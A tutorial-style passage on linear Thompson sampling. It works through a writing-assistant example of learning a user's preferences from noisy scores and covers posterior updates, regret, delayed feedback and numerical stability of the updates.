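# Thompson sampling for learning a linear reward function from noisy scores

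## The learning problem and its terms

Thompson sampling is a method for making repeated choices when the value of each option is uncertain. It keeps a probability distribution over possible explanations of the rewards so far, draws one explanation at random, and takes the action that would be best if that explanation were true. In the linear version, the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the action, and each explanation is a set of weights.

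For example, a writing assistant drafts three replies to each incoming email and shows one to its user, who scores it on a slider from −3 (bad) to +3 (good). Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each draft's brevity and warmth. Draft A is brief and cold, (1, 0). Draft B is long and warm, (0, 1). Draft C is fairly brief and fairly warm, (0.6, 0.6). The assistant has to learn how much this user cares about brevity and warmth while still showing good drafts.

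### The model and the loop

The list of numbers that describes an action in its context is the feature vector φ, and it has *d* entries (here two). The weights θ are *d* unknown numbers that turn features into expected reward. The score *r* is the inner product of the two lists plus noise:

$$r = \theta^\top \phi + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = \sigma^2 .$$

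Suppose the user's true weights are θ = (0.4, 0.8). Draft A then has an expected score of 0.4, draft B of 0.8, and draft C of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the noise variance σ² is 1, scores for the same draft typically vary by about a point either way, which is more than the 0.4 gap between the best draft and the worst, so a score of +1.0 for draft A would be ordinary. A draft with neither brevity nor warmth has an expected score of zero under this model, so the scale must be centred at zero; on another scale, the designer would add a feature that always equals 1. Agrawal and Goyal (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, call the assumption that some such θ exists "linear realizability".

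Each round has four steps:

1. An email arrives, and the assistant computes φ for every draft.
2. It picks one draft.
3. The user returns one score for that draft.
4. The assistant updates its distribution over θ.

The email is the context, and it affects the problem only by determining which feature vectors are available. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) formalizes this by treating a context as a change in the set of available actions. The three drafts in the example keep the same features every round, but the method also allows the features to change. Agrawal and Goyal let an adversary choose the feature vectors after seeing all earlier choices and scores.

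*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) applies much the same loop to news pages. In its simpler algorithm, the system observes the features of all available articles, shows one and receives one payoff. Each article has its own weights, so a payoff changes the estimate for that article alone. The writing assistant instead has one θ for all drafts, so a score for draft C also affects the predictions for A and B.

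### Why the learner has to explore

The user scores only the draft on the screen, so the scores the other two would have earned stay unknown. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Zhou, 2015) lists this partial feedback among the challenges of contextual bandit problems. The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and "contextual" means that the learner sees side information before choosing. Unlike in ordinary regression, where the data set is given in advance, the assistant's own choices determine which data it collects.

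Suppose an assistant never experiments and always shows the draft with the highest estimated score. It starts with both weights estimated at zero, breaks the tie by showing A, and receives +1.0. The brevity estimate goes up, but the warmth estimate stays at zero because A has no warmth and its score carries no information about that weight. A now looks best, so the assistant shows it again. After many rounds the brevity estimate settles near its true value of 0.4, and the predictions are 0.4 for A, 0.24 for C and 0 for B. The prediction for A is right, but the assistant loses 0.4 per round compared with showing B, and does so forever unless an early run of bad scores pushes the brevity estimate below zero.

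Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated the same trap without features. Three actions gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Over ten thousand simulations of a thousand rounds each, a "greedy" learner, which never explored, sometimes kept choosing a poor action. Two early successes from the worst action are enough to cause this, because further trials bring its estimate to about 0.7 while the untried actions stay at their initial estimate of 0.5. Thompson sampling's average loss per round fell toward zero over time, but the greedy learner's did not.

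Some problems don't require exploration. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, showed that a greedy learner eventually succeeds if the problem has a property called "partial identifiability", and that otherwise its losses keep growing in proportion to time. Where the property holds, nearly any algorithm succeeds. The three-draft example lacks it, so the greedy assistant can go on losing 0.4 a round. Exploring with draft C wouldn't help much, because its scores reveal the sum of the two weights but not which is larger. The assistant needs scores from drafts whose features differ in direction.

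### Prior, likelihood and posterior

To explore sensibly, the assistant has to track its uncertainty about θ, which a single best estimate doesn't capture. The Bayesian approach uses three distributions.

The prior is the distribution over the weights before any scores arrive. Here it is a Gaussian, N(μ₀, Σ₀), with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. In the example, both weights have prior mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the assistant starts with no preference for or against brevity or warmth.

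The likelihood is the assumed probability of a score given the weights and the features. With Gaussian noise it is

$$p(r \mid \theta, \phi) = N(r;\ \theta^\top\phi,\ \sigma^2).$$

The posterior is the distribution over the weights given the prior and all scores so far. If φ₁, …, φₜ are the feature vectors of the drafts shown and r₁, …, rₜ their scores, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid r_1,\dots,r_t) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\prod_{s=1}^{t} p(r_s \mid \theta, \phi_s).$$

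The Bayesian update shifts probability toward weights θ that make the recorded scores more likely. If the prior and likelihood are both Gaussian, the posterior is also Gaussian, and computing it takes a few lines of matrix arithmetic. Thompson sampling then draws one θ from the posterior and shows the draft with the largest θᵀφ.

The likelihood is an assumption about the user, and real scores may not follow it. For some purposes, at least, this does little harm. Agrawal and Goyal use the Gaussian prior and likelihood only to construct the algorithm, and their guarantee requires only that the expected score be linear and that the noise have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

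### Regret

The standard measure of how well a learner chose is regret, the expected reward lost over T rounds by not taking the best action each time. Write φₜ(a) for the features of action *a* in round *t*, and aₜ for the action the learner took. For fixed true weights θ, Russo and Van Roy's definition becomes

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T,\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\ \theta^\top\phi_t(a) - \theta^\top\phi_t(a_t)\ \Big|\ \theta\Big].$$

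The expectation is over the noise in the scores and any randomness in the learner's choices. Two possible users illustrate regret, one with weights (0.4, 0.8) and the other with weights (0.8, 0.4).

| Draft | Features | Expected score, θ = (0.4, 0.8) | Regret per showing | Expected score, θ = (0.8, 0.4) | Regret per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
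| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Suppose the assistant shows A, then A again, then C, whatever the scores. For the user who prefers warmth, the three-round regret is 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.88. This regret does not depend on the actual scores, so even if the first showing of A happened to earn +1.0, more than the best draft earns on average, that round would still add 0.40. Some authors define regret with realised rewards instead, and Agrawal and Goyal obtain the same bounds either way. For the user who prefers brevity, the same three choices give a regret of 0 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.08.

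Frequentist regret is the regret for one fixed set of true weights, usually the least favourable one. If these two users were the only possibilities, the least favourable case would be 0.88. Bayesian regret is the average over true weights drawn from the prior:

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{prior}}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(T,\theta)\big].$$

With a prior that gives each user probability one half, it is (0.88 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.48.

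The two measures differ widely only when regret depends heavily on which θ is true, as Russo and Van Roy point out. An assistant that showed A, C and B in turn would have a regret of 0.48 with either user, so the average would equal the worst case. A bound on Bayesian regret also limits the probability that an individual user has high regret. By Markov's inequality, if the average is R, at most a tenth of the prior probability can lie on weights for which the regret is 10R or more. But the average does not protect a user whose weights fall in that tenth.

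### What "linear" rules out and what it allows

The model is linear in the weights, but the features can be nonlinear functions of the email and the draft. The reward functions it can represent therefore depend on the choice of features.

If brevity and warmth are the only features, the expected score of C must be 0.6 times the sum of the expected scores of A and B. But a user might find A curt and B gushing and love the mixture in C, with true average scores of 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.5 for C. No θ fits all three averages. More scores won't fix this, because the posterior will narrow around weights that are a compromise between the averages.

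The remedy is to add features to φ. A feature equal to brevity times warmth would let the model include C's bonus. Features can also combine the action with the context. In Zhou's example of news recommendation, the feature vector can describe a pairing of user and article. For the assistant, a third feature could equal warmth when the email is about business and zero otherwise. With weights (0.4, 0.8, −1.0), draft B then has an expected score of 0.8 in personal mail and −0.2 in business mail, and the model is still linear. Each interaction adds a weight to learn, and twenty basic features form 190 pairs.

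The features can also come from a trained network. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Warnell and colleagues on learning Atari games from human feedback, which used a pre-trained autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it) to represent the screen. A linear model can use such features as long as they stay fixed while the scores come in. If the network changes, the feature vectors paired with earlier scores are out of date and must be recomputed.

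Assuming a linear reward function is restrictive, but it lets the learner apply what it learns in one context to others. Zhou analyzes the alternative of running a separate bandit algorithm for each distinct context. The regret bound then grows with the square root of the number of contexts, so it is ten times as large for a hundred kinds of email as for one, and the approach fails when contexts vary continuously. The bounds for linear methods depend on *d* instead of the number of contexts.

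### Learned rewards and rewards given in advance

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn sequences of actions from rewards, a designer usually writes the reward function before training starts. In Zhang and colleagues' running example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game engine supplies the reward as points. The points may be hard for the agent to get, but they are not a mistaken estimate of something else.

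The writing assistant must estimate the reward function from noisy scores for the drafts it has shown, using a posterior over the weights that might have produced those scores. The estimate is most likely to be wrong for drafts unlike any the user has scored. It also depends on what a score means. Zhang and colleagues divide methods for learning from human evaluations into those that treat the feedback as a reward for the present action and those that treat it as a forecast of how well things will go from here. When actions have no consequences beyond their own scores, both interpretations rank them in the same order. The linear model treats the score as a reward, an assumption that fails when people grade relative to what they have come to expect.

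### Origins and scope

Thompson proposed the method in 1933, in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, as a way to divide experimental effort between two treatments in a clinical trial. In planning research, he saw "no objection to the use of data, however meagre, as a guide to action" when the action couldn't wait for more. His proposal went mostly unread for decades. According to Agrawal and Goyal, researchers in reinforcement learning later arrived at the idea independently, among them Wyatt in 1997, Strens in 2000, and Ortega and Braun in 2010.

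Interest in Thompson sampling revived around 2010, when experiments showed it doing as well as or better than its main alternative, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which takes the action with the highest plausible reward. In 2012, Chapelle and Li posed the lack of theoretical guarantees as an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory. Agrawal and Goyal gave the first guarantee for linear rewards with contexts. They proved that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Their earlier, weaker bound, which Russo and Van Roy quote, grew with $d^2$.

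This setup assumes that each choice affects only its own score. The assistant's draft today must not change which emails arrive tomorrow or how the user feels about warmth next week. Zhou uses the same condition to distinguish bandit problems from reinforcement learning, since actions in a bandit problem do not change the state of the world.

Posterior sampling also extends to reinforcement learning. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed Strens's method, in which the learner draws one complete model of the environment at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, explain that uncertainty is harder to represent in this setting because an action with a poor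 immediate reward may still be the right one if it leads to better rewards later.

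## Updating the posterior when a score arrives

With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule updates the posterior by adding one term to the precision matrix Λ, the inverse of the posterior covariance Σ, and another to the information vector *h* = Λμ, where μ is the posterior mean. Λ and *h* determine the whole posterior, so later updates don't require the earlier scores. With two features, Λ and *h* contain five distinct numbers.

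### Completing the square

Suppose the current distribution over the weights is N(μ, Λ⁻¹), and a draft with features φ earns the score *r*. The log of the new density is the log prior plus the log likelihood:

$$\log p(\theta \mid r) = -\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^\top\Lambda(\theta-\mu)\;-\;\frac{(r-\theta^\top\phi)^2}{2\sigma^2}\;+\;\text{const}.$$

Multiplying out both squares and sorting the terms by how they involve θ gives

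$$\log p(\theta \mid r) = -\tfrac12\,\theta^\top\Big(\Lambda+\frac{\phi\phi^\top}{\sigma^2}\Big)\theta\;+\;\theta^\top\Big(\Lambda\mu+\frac{r\phi}{\sigma^2}\Big)\;+\;\text{const}.$$

Here φφᵀ is the matrix with φᵢφⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. Terms such as *r*² do not contain θ, so they go into the constant. Call the matrix in the first bracket Λ′ and the vector in the second *h*′. A Gaussian with precision Λ′ and mean μ′ has the log density

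$$-\tfrac12(\theta-\mu')^\top\Lambda'(\theta-\mu')+\text{const} = -\tfrac12\,\theta^\top\Lambda'\theta+\theta^\top\Lambda'\mu'+\text{const},$$

which matches the previous line exactly when Λ′μ′ = *h*′. The new posterior is therefore Gaussian, and the update is

$$\Lambda' = \Lambda+\frac{\phi\phi^\top}{\sigma^2},\qquad h' = h+\frac{r\,\phi}{\sigma^2},\qquad \mu' \text{ solves } \Lambda'\mu'=h'.$$

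Agrawal and Goyal carry out this derivation for a special case in which the noise variance and the prior covariance share a common factor. That factor cancels out of the mean and affects only the width of the distribution. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, give the posterior for any prior covariance Σ₀. With a prior mean μ₀ added, the result after *t* scores is

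$$\Lambda_t=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^t\phi_s\phi_s^\top,\qquad h_t=\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^t r_s\phi_s .$$

The mean μₜ is also the regularised least squares, or ridge regression, estimate of θ. It minimises the sum of squared prediction errors divided by σ², plus a penalty (θ − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(θ − μ₀) for distance from the prior mean. The Bayesian version adds the covariance, which Thompson sampling needs for its draws.

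### Two scores worked in full

Suppose a new user's true weights are unknown. The prior is still N(0, I), where I is the identity matrix. This user scores more consistently than the last one, and the assistant assumes σ² = 0.25, meaning that scores for the same draft typically vary by about half a point. The designer has to choose both the prior and σ². Drafts A, B and C are joined by draft D, which is fairly brief and quite warm, with features (0.6, 0.8).

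The assistant shows draft A, φ = (1, 0), and the user gives it 0.8. Since 1/σ² = 4, the update adds 4 to the top-left entry of the precision matrix and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to the first entry of *h*:

$$\Lambda_1=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_1=\begin{pmatrix}3.2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.64\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variances are 1/5 = 0.2 for brevity and 1 for warmth. The brevity estimate is 0.64 rather than 0.8 because the prior still contributes a fifth of the precision and pulls the estimate towards zero.

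Next the assistant shows draft D, and the user gives it −0.2. The matrix φφᵀ has entries 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64. Multiplying by 4 and adding gives

$$\Lambda_2=\begin{pmatrix}6.44&1.92\\1.92&3.56\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_2=\begin{pmatrix}3.2-0.48\\0-0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.72\\-0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of Λ₂ is 6.44 × 3.56 − 1.92² = 19.24, so

$$\Sigma_2=\frac{1}{19.24}\begin{pmatrix}3.56&-1.92\\-1.92&6.44\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.185&-0.100\\-0.100&0.335\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu_2=\Sigma_2h_2\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.567\\-0.486\end{pmatrix}.$$

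On two scores' evidence, this user likes brevity and probably dislikes warmth.

A distribution over weights implies a distribution over each draft's expected score. If the weights are Gaussian, the expected score is also Gaussian, with mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ, as Jeunen (2025) sets out in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*. For the four drafts, this gives the following means, with standard deviations in brackets.

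| Draft | Features | Before any score | After A scored 0.8 | After D scored −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 (1.00) | 0.640 (0.45) | 0.567 (0.43) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) | −0.486 (0.58) |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 (0.85) | 0.384 (0.66) | 0.049 (0.34) |
| D | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 (1.00) | 0.384 (0.84) | −0.048 (0.43) |

The user has never seen B or C, yet both rows changed.

### The update as a correction to a prediction

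The same update has a second form, which tracks the mean and covariance directly and avoids solving a linear system. To get it, rewrite *h*′ using Λ = Λ′ − φφᵀ/σ²:

$$h' = \Lambda\mu+\frac{r\phi}{\sigma^2}=\Lambda'\mu+\frac{\phi}{\sigma^2}\,(r-\phi^\top\mu).$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Λ′ turns this into "old mean plus gain times prediction error":

$$\mu'=\mu+k\,(r-\phi^\top\mu),\qquad k=\frac{\Sigma\phi}{\sigma^2+\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}.$$

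The expression for the gain *k* comes from the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, meaning the addition of a single outer product such as φφᵀ/σ². Applied to the precision matrix, it yields the new covariance:

$$\Sigma'=\Sigma-\frac{\Sigma\phi\,\phi^\top\Sigma}{\sigma^2+\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}.$$

For the second score, the old mean (0.64, 0) predicts 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 for draft D. The user gave −0.2, so the prediction error is −0.584. The vector Σ₁φ is (0.2 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (0.12, 0.8), the variance φᵀΣ₁φ is 0.712, and the denominator is 0.712 + 0.25 = 0.962. The gain is then (0.125, 0.832), and the new mean is

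$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64\\0\end{pmatrix}-0.584\begin{pmatrix}0.125\\0.832\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.567\\-0.486\end{pmatrix},$$

the same as before. The covariance formula also reproduces Σ₂. For example, the warmth variance is 1 − 0.8²/0.962 ≈ 0.335.

This form shows more clearly how the update divides a prediction error between the weights. The warmth estimate moved by almost half a point and the brevity estimate by only 0.07, although D has nearly as much brevity as warmth. The score for A had already determined the brevity weight fairly well, so most of the correction went to the warmth weight, which was still uncertain.

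### What follows from the formulas

The update of the precision matrix does not use the scores, so for a given set of scored drafts, the covariance is the same whatever the scores were. The assistant can therefore work out before showing a draft how much its score will reduce the uncertainty. But this also means that a surprising score cannot widen the posterior. If the user had given D a −3, the mean would have jumped to (0.218, −2.814), but the standard deviation of the warmth weight would still be 0.58, even though a prediction error of more than three points, when the noise is supposedly about half a point, should make a designer doubt the model.

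If the update to the precision matrix depends on the score, the result is not the correct posterior. Hertsch (2026), in *Kairos*, describes a news recommender with rewards of 0 or 1 whose printed algorithm changes the matrix only when the reward is positive. Suppose an article type has one feature, equal to 1, and earned 5 clicks in 100 showings. With a prior precision of 1 and unit noise variance, the correct estimate is 5/101, or about 0.05. Skipping the matrix update for the 95 showings without a click gives 5/6, or about 0.83.

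Uncertainty falls only in directions the assistant has tried. For any direction *v* in weight space, a score raises the precision vᵀΛv by (vᵀφ)²/σ², which is zero if φ has no component along *v*. After the first score the warmth variance was still 1, and a thousand more scores for A alone would have left it at 1. This is why the greedy assistant that always showed draft A was stuck. With a posterior, the assistant can at least tell which weight is unknown.

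Scores for mixed drafts make the weights correlated. The score for D constrains the sum 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂, so if brevity is worth more than 0.567, warmth is probably worth less than −0.486. The correlation is −0.40. Scores for A then reduce uncertainty about warmth, even though A has none, because they help determine how much of D's bad score was due to brevity. One more score for A would lower the warmth variance from 0.335 to 0.312. A program that stores only the individual variances to save memory loses the correlation, so a score for A would not update its estimate of warmth.

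Given the recorded drafts and scores, the posterior is the same whether the assistant picked the drafts by Thompson sampling, a greedy rule or a coin flip, provided each choice depended only on the recorded history and the assistant's own random numbers. The probability of the record is a product over rounds, and each round contributes the probability of choosing that draft given the record so far, times the probability of the score given θ and φ. Under this condition the first factor does not contain θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised. The condition fails if, say, a colleague who knows the user well selects draft B, because that selection is itself evidence about θ and the update leaves it out.

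This does not carry over to ordinary confidence intervals. The lecture notes *Linear Bandits and Thompson Sampling* (Fiez, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) give the example of a learner who collects scores of +1 or −1, equally likely, and stops when the total reaches +1. The true mean is zero, but the expected average at stopping is about 0.57. When the learner does this for each of *d* features in turn, the error in the sum of the estimated weights, relative to its usual standard error, grows like √*d*. Fiez and colleagues write that several published analyses overlooked this dependence, including the one in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*.

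The two results are compatible because they average over different things. The posterior is correct on average over users drawn from the prior. For one user with a fixed θ, the way the assistant collected its data can bias the posterior mean. If the first few scores for warm drafts are low by chance, the assistant may stop showing them and keep its low estimate. If those scores are high by chance, it shows more warm drafts and corrects the estimate.

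### Late scores and batches

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which covers the Gaussian case among others, describes the sequential update as treating each posterior as the prior for the next score. Because Λₜ and *h*ₜ are both sums, processing the same scores in any order gives the same posterior.

Suppose the user had scored D before A. The score of −0.2 for D would have moved the mean from (0, 0) to (−0.096, −0.128). The predicted score for A would then have been −0.096, so A's score of 0.8 would have given an error of 0.896. With a gain of (0.740, −0.399), the mean would have moved to (0.567, −0.486). The order of the scores changes the intermediate posterior but not the final one.

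This holds as long as the weights stay fixed. With drifting tastes, older scores should count for less, and order would matter.

A late score therefore needs no special treatment. If the user rates Monday's draft on Thursday, the assistant adds φφᵀ/σ² to Λ and *r*φ/σ² to *h* on Thursday, and the posterior is the same as if the score had arrived on Monday. The assistant must keep the feature vector it used on Monday, since recomputing the features later may give different numbers. For a batch of scores, it adds all the terms at once. If the user changes D's score from −0.2 to +0.2, the assistant adds 0.4φ/σ² to *h* and leaves Λ unchanged, and the mean becomes (0.617, −0.153).

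The two additions must happen together. If the assistant updates Λ when it shows the draft but updates *h* only when the score arrives, the missing score counts as a zero until then. For D, this would have moved the mean to (0.592, −0.319) before the user had responded.

The scores that have arrived must also be a fair sample of all the scores. If, for a given draft, the delay does not depend on the score, then which scores are missing carries no information about θ, and the assistant can ignore it. But suppose a user likes draft D on half of days and gives it +1 at once, while on the other half it annoys them and they wait a week before giving it −1. D's average score is 0, yet for the first week the assistant sees only +1s. The posterior corrects itself once the late scores arrive, but in some systems they never do. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang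 and Mansour, 2026) mentions earlier work on rewards of 0 or 1 in which the zeros never appear.

If scores arrive after random delays, a proper posterior would have to include the delays. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) notes that, in its setting, true Thompson sampling would need a prior over the possible delay distributions as well as the weights. It says there is little hope of finding a prior that allows efficient sampling, and proposes a randomised rule "in the spirit of Thompson sampling" instead.

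### What a delay costs

Late scores do no lasting damage to the posterior, but until they arrive the assistant bases its choices on an outdated one. Before the score for D comes in, the warmth weight has mean 0, so it is positive in half of all draws. After the score, it is positive in only about one in five. If ten emails arrive in between, the assistant shows warm drafts more often than it should for all ten. The effect of a delay depends on how many choices the assistant makes in the meantime, so a day's delay is trivial for someone who gets three emails a day but considerable for someone who gets three hundred.

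Thompson sampling handles delayed scores fairly well because it draws new weights every round. Even with a frozen posterior, ten emails get a mixture of drafts, and the scores that arrive later cover several directions. An upper confidence bound rule with the same frozen information would pick the same draft ten times. Agrawal and Goyal cite experiments by Chapelle and Li in which Thompson sampling was more robust to delayed and batched feedback than the alternatives, though in 2014 they listed the theory of delayed feedback as an open problem.

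Several papers have since filled in parts of that theory. *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022) gives a regret guarantee for plain Thompson sampling, updated whenever a reward arrives, when the actions are separate and share no features. The guarantee holds for any distribution of delays, even one with an infinite mean. In the paper's simulations, the unmodified method matched or beat algorithms designed for delay. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) analyses batching, also for separate actions. With *N* actions, freezing the posterior within each batch still gives regret of order $\sqrt{NT\ln N}$. The number of batches needs to grow only like *N* log *T*, so running ten times as long adds a fixed number of updates. These results support updating the posterior in batches of delayed feedback, which Jeunen says practitioners typically do.

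For linear rewards, *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) presents a delayed version of Thompson sampling that conditions on the scores received so far, and uses the Gaussian case to show how to make the incremental update efficient. *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) gives a regret bound for reinforcement learning in which delay adds a separate term. That term grows with *d*² and the expected delay but, apart from logarithmic factors, not with *T*, so in a long enough run it becomes negligible compared with the regret the learner would have without delay.

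The factor of *d*² may be larger than necessary. Schlisselberg and colleagues proved that when delays do not depend on the scores, an algorithm can limit the extra regret to the largest expected delay of any action, regardless of *d*. Their algorithm eliminates actions in phases, so the result does not automatically apply to Thompson sampling. They also proved that when delays do depend on the scores, an extra factor of √*d* is unavoidable, up to logarithms. With a hundred features, this makes the penalty about ten times as large. If the delay is proportional to how bad the outcome was, the loss can be as large as the longest possible delay, even when the best action gets its feedback immediately. A user who answers promptly when pleased but puts off answering when annoyed is close to this case.

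### Pseudocode and cost

The following version handles immediate, late and batched scores the same way. It stores Λ as its Cholesky factor *L*, the lower-triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Λ.

```
setup:
    Λ ← inverse of Σ0
    h ← Λ μ0
    L ← Cholesky factor of Λ
    pending ← empty table;  log ← empty list

when email t arrives:
    compute φ for every draft
    solve L Lᵀ μ = h for μ
    draw z from N(0, I) and solve Lᵀ x = z for x
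    θ ← μ + x
    show the draft with the largest θᵀφ
    pending[t] ← features of that draft

when a score r for email s arrives:
    φ ← pending[s];  delete pending[s]
    Λ ← Λ + φφᵀ/σ²
    h ← h + rφ/σ²
    L ← rank-one update of L with φ/σ
    append (φ, r) to log

every d scores:
    L ← Cholesky factor of Λ, computed afresh
```

Deleting the entry from the table prevents a score from being added twice if the user's app sends it twice. Adding it again would shrink the variance as though it were a second, independent score.

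Processing each score takes on the order of *d*² operations, because φφᵀ has *d*² entries and updating *L* changes about half as many. Solving the triangular systems for μ and for the draw takes about the same number. Inverting or factorising Λ from scratch takes on the order of *d*³. Hertsch's news recommender uses feature vectors of length 768, for which *d*² is about 590,000 and *d*³ about 453 million. Apart from the log, memory use is also on the order of *d*² and doesn't grow with the number of scores.

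With one user and a few emails an hour, the writing assistant can use the simplest program, which stores only Λ and *h* and factorises Λ afresh for each draw. An ordinary computer factorises a 768 × 768 matrix in well under a second. Rank-one updates become worthwhile with thousands of features or thousands of scores a second.

The Woodbury formula generalises Sherman–Morrison to a batch of *m* scores, replacing the division with an *m* × *m* linear system to solve. It is useful when *m* is much smaller than *d*. For larger batches, adding all the terms to Λ and factorising once is at least as good.

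### Rounding errors

The covariance and precision forms of the update are mathematically equivalent, but the covariance form can lose accuracy because it subtracts where the precision form adds. Computers store a limited number of digits, and subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses most of the accurate digits.

With a very vague prior, rounding can make the covariance form return a variance of zero, even when there is only one weight. Suppose the prior variance is 10⁷ and the program uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. After one score with φ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the variance should be almost exactly 0.25. The covariance form computes 10⁷ − 10¹⁴/(10⁷ + 0.25), but the computer rounds 10⁷ + 0.25 to 10⁷ and gets 0. The gain is then zero too, so no later score will ever change this weight. The precision form computes 10⁻⁷ + 4, rounds it to 4 and gets a variance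 of 0.25.

*Instability of the Sherman-Morrison formula and stabilization by iterative refinement* (Hashemi and Nakatsukasa, 2025) identifies the general cause. The formula solves the new system by first solving the old one and then subtracting a correction. If the old matrix is nearly singular, the first solution can be enormous even though the final answer is moderate. In the example with one weight and a score of 0.8, *h* is 3.2, the first solution is 3.2 × 10⁷, and the final answer is 0.8. The subtraction loses nearly half of the about sixteen digits that 64-bit arithmetic carries. An assistant has such a matrix when its prior is vague on some weights and many scores bear on others.

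Their remedy is iterative refinement. The program computes the residual *h* − Λμ, which would be zero if μ were exact, solves for the correction with the same formula, and adds it to μ. One such step doubles the computation. They proved that it works under conditions that a program can check as it runs, and in all their experiments repeated steps eventually gave a stable solution. A follow-up, *Error bounds for the Sherman-Morrison formula and its modification with improved stability* (Hashemi and Nakatsukasa, 2026), builds the self-correction into the formula, which then needs three solves instead of two. The modified formula was stable in every experiment they ran, but they have not proved that it always is.

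Both papers assume that the program can still solve systems with the old matrix accurately. An assistant that stores only Σ and overwrites it after every score is less accurate, because each update starts with the errors left by the previous one. *A Note on the Stability of the Sherman-Morrison-Woodbury Formula* (2025) bounds the error for a single update that starts from an approximate inverse. Over thousands of updates, the stored matrix can drift until it is no longer a valid covariance and gives some draft a negative variance.

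The Cholesky factor avoids that particular failure. For any *L* without zeros on its diagonal, LLᵀ is a valid precision matrix, and the variance of a draft's expected score is the squared length of the solution *y* of L*y* = φ, which cannot be negative. In the example,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2.538&0\\0.757&1.728\end{pmatrix}.$$

The program finds the mean without computing a matrix inverse. It first solves L*w* = *h*₂ from the top down, giving *w* = (1.072, −0.839), and then solves Lᵀμ = *w* from the bottom up, again giving μ = (0.567, −0.486).

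Standard numerical libraries often include a rank-one update for triangular factors. *Scalable LinUCB* (2025) derives a related update that is short enough to write by hand. With *x* = L⁻¹φ/σ, it replaces *L* with L(I + α*xx*ᵀ), where α satisfies 1 + α‖*x*‖² = √(1 + ‖*x*‖²). Squaring that condition confirms that the new factor times its transpose equals Λ + φφᵀ/σ². But the new factor is no longer triangular, so forward and back substitution cannot be used with it.

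Hertsch compared Cholesky and Sherman–Morrison updates in 1,000 simulated runs and reports that Sherman–Morrison diverged while Cholesky stayed accurate. This is weak evidence by itself because the study was small, with 385 articles and no live users, and the simulation is described only briefly. The argument from the structure of LLᵀ is stronger and does not depend on the experiment.

Cholesky updates still accumulate small errors, and factorising Λ afresh clears them. This takes on the order of *d*³ operations, so doing it once every *d* scores adds only about *d*² per score and leaves the overall order of the computation unchanged. Correcting errors in Λ and *h* themselves requires the recorded features and scores. The program can rebuild both sums from these records, say once a night, and compare them with the running versions. A discrepancy much larger than rounding error usually points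 to a bug, such as a duplicated score or a feature vector that changed between showing and scoring.

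## Choosing the prior and the noise variance

In the worked example, the designer assumed a prior of N(0, I) and a noise variance of 0.25. Other values would have led the assistant to show different drafts, and some would have kept it from ever finding the best one.

### Ridge regression and the width of the draws

Suppose every weight has prior mean 0 and the same prior variance τ², so that Σ₀ = τ²I. Multiplying Λ and *h* by σ² then gives

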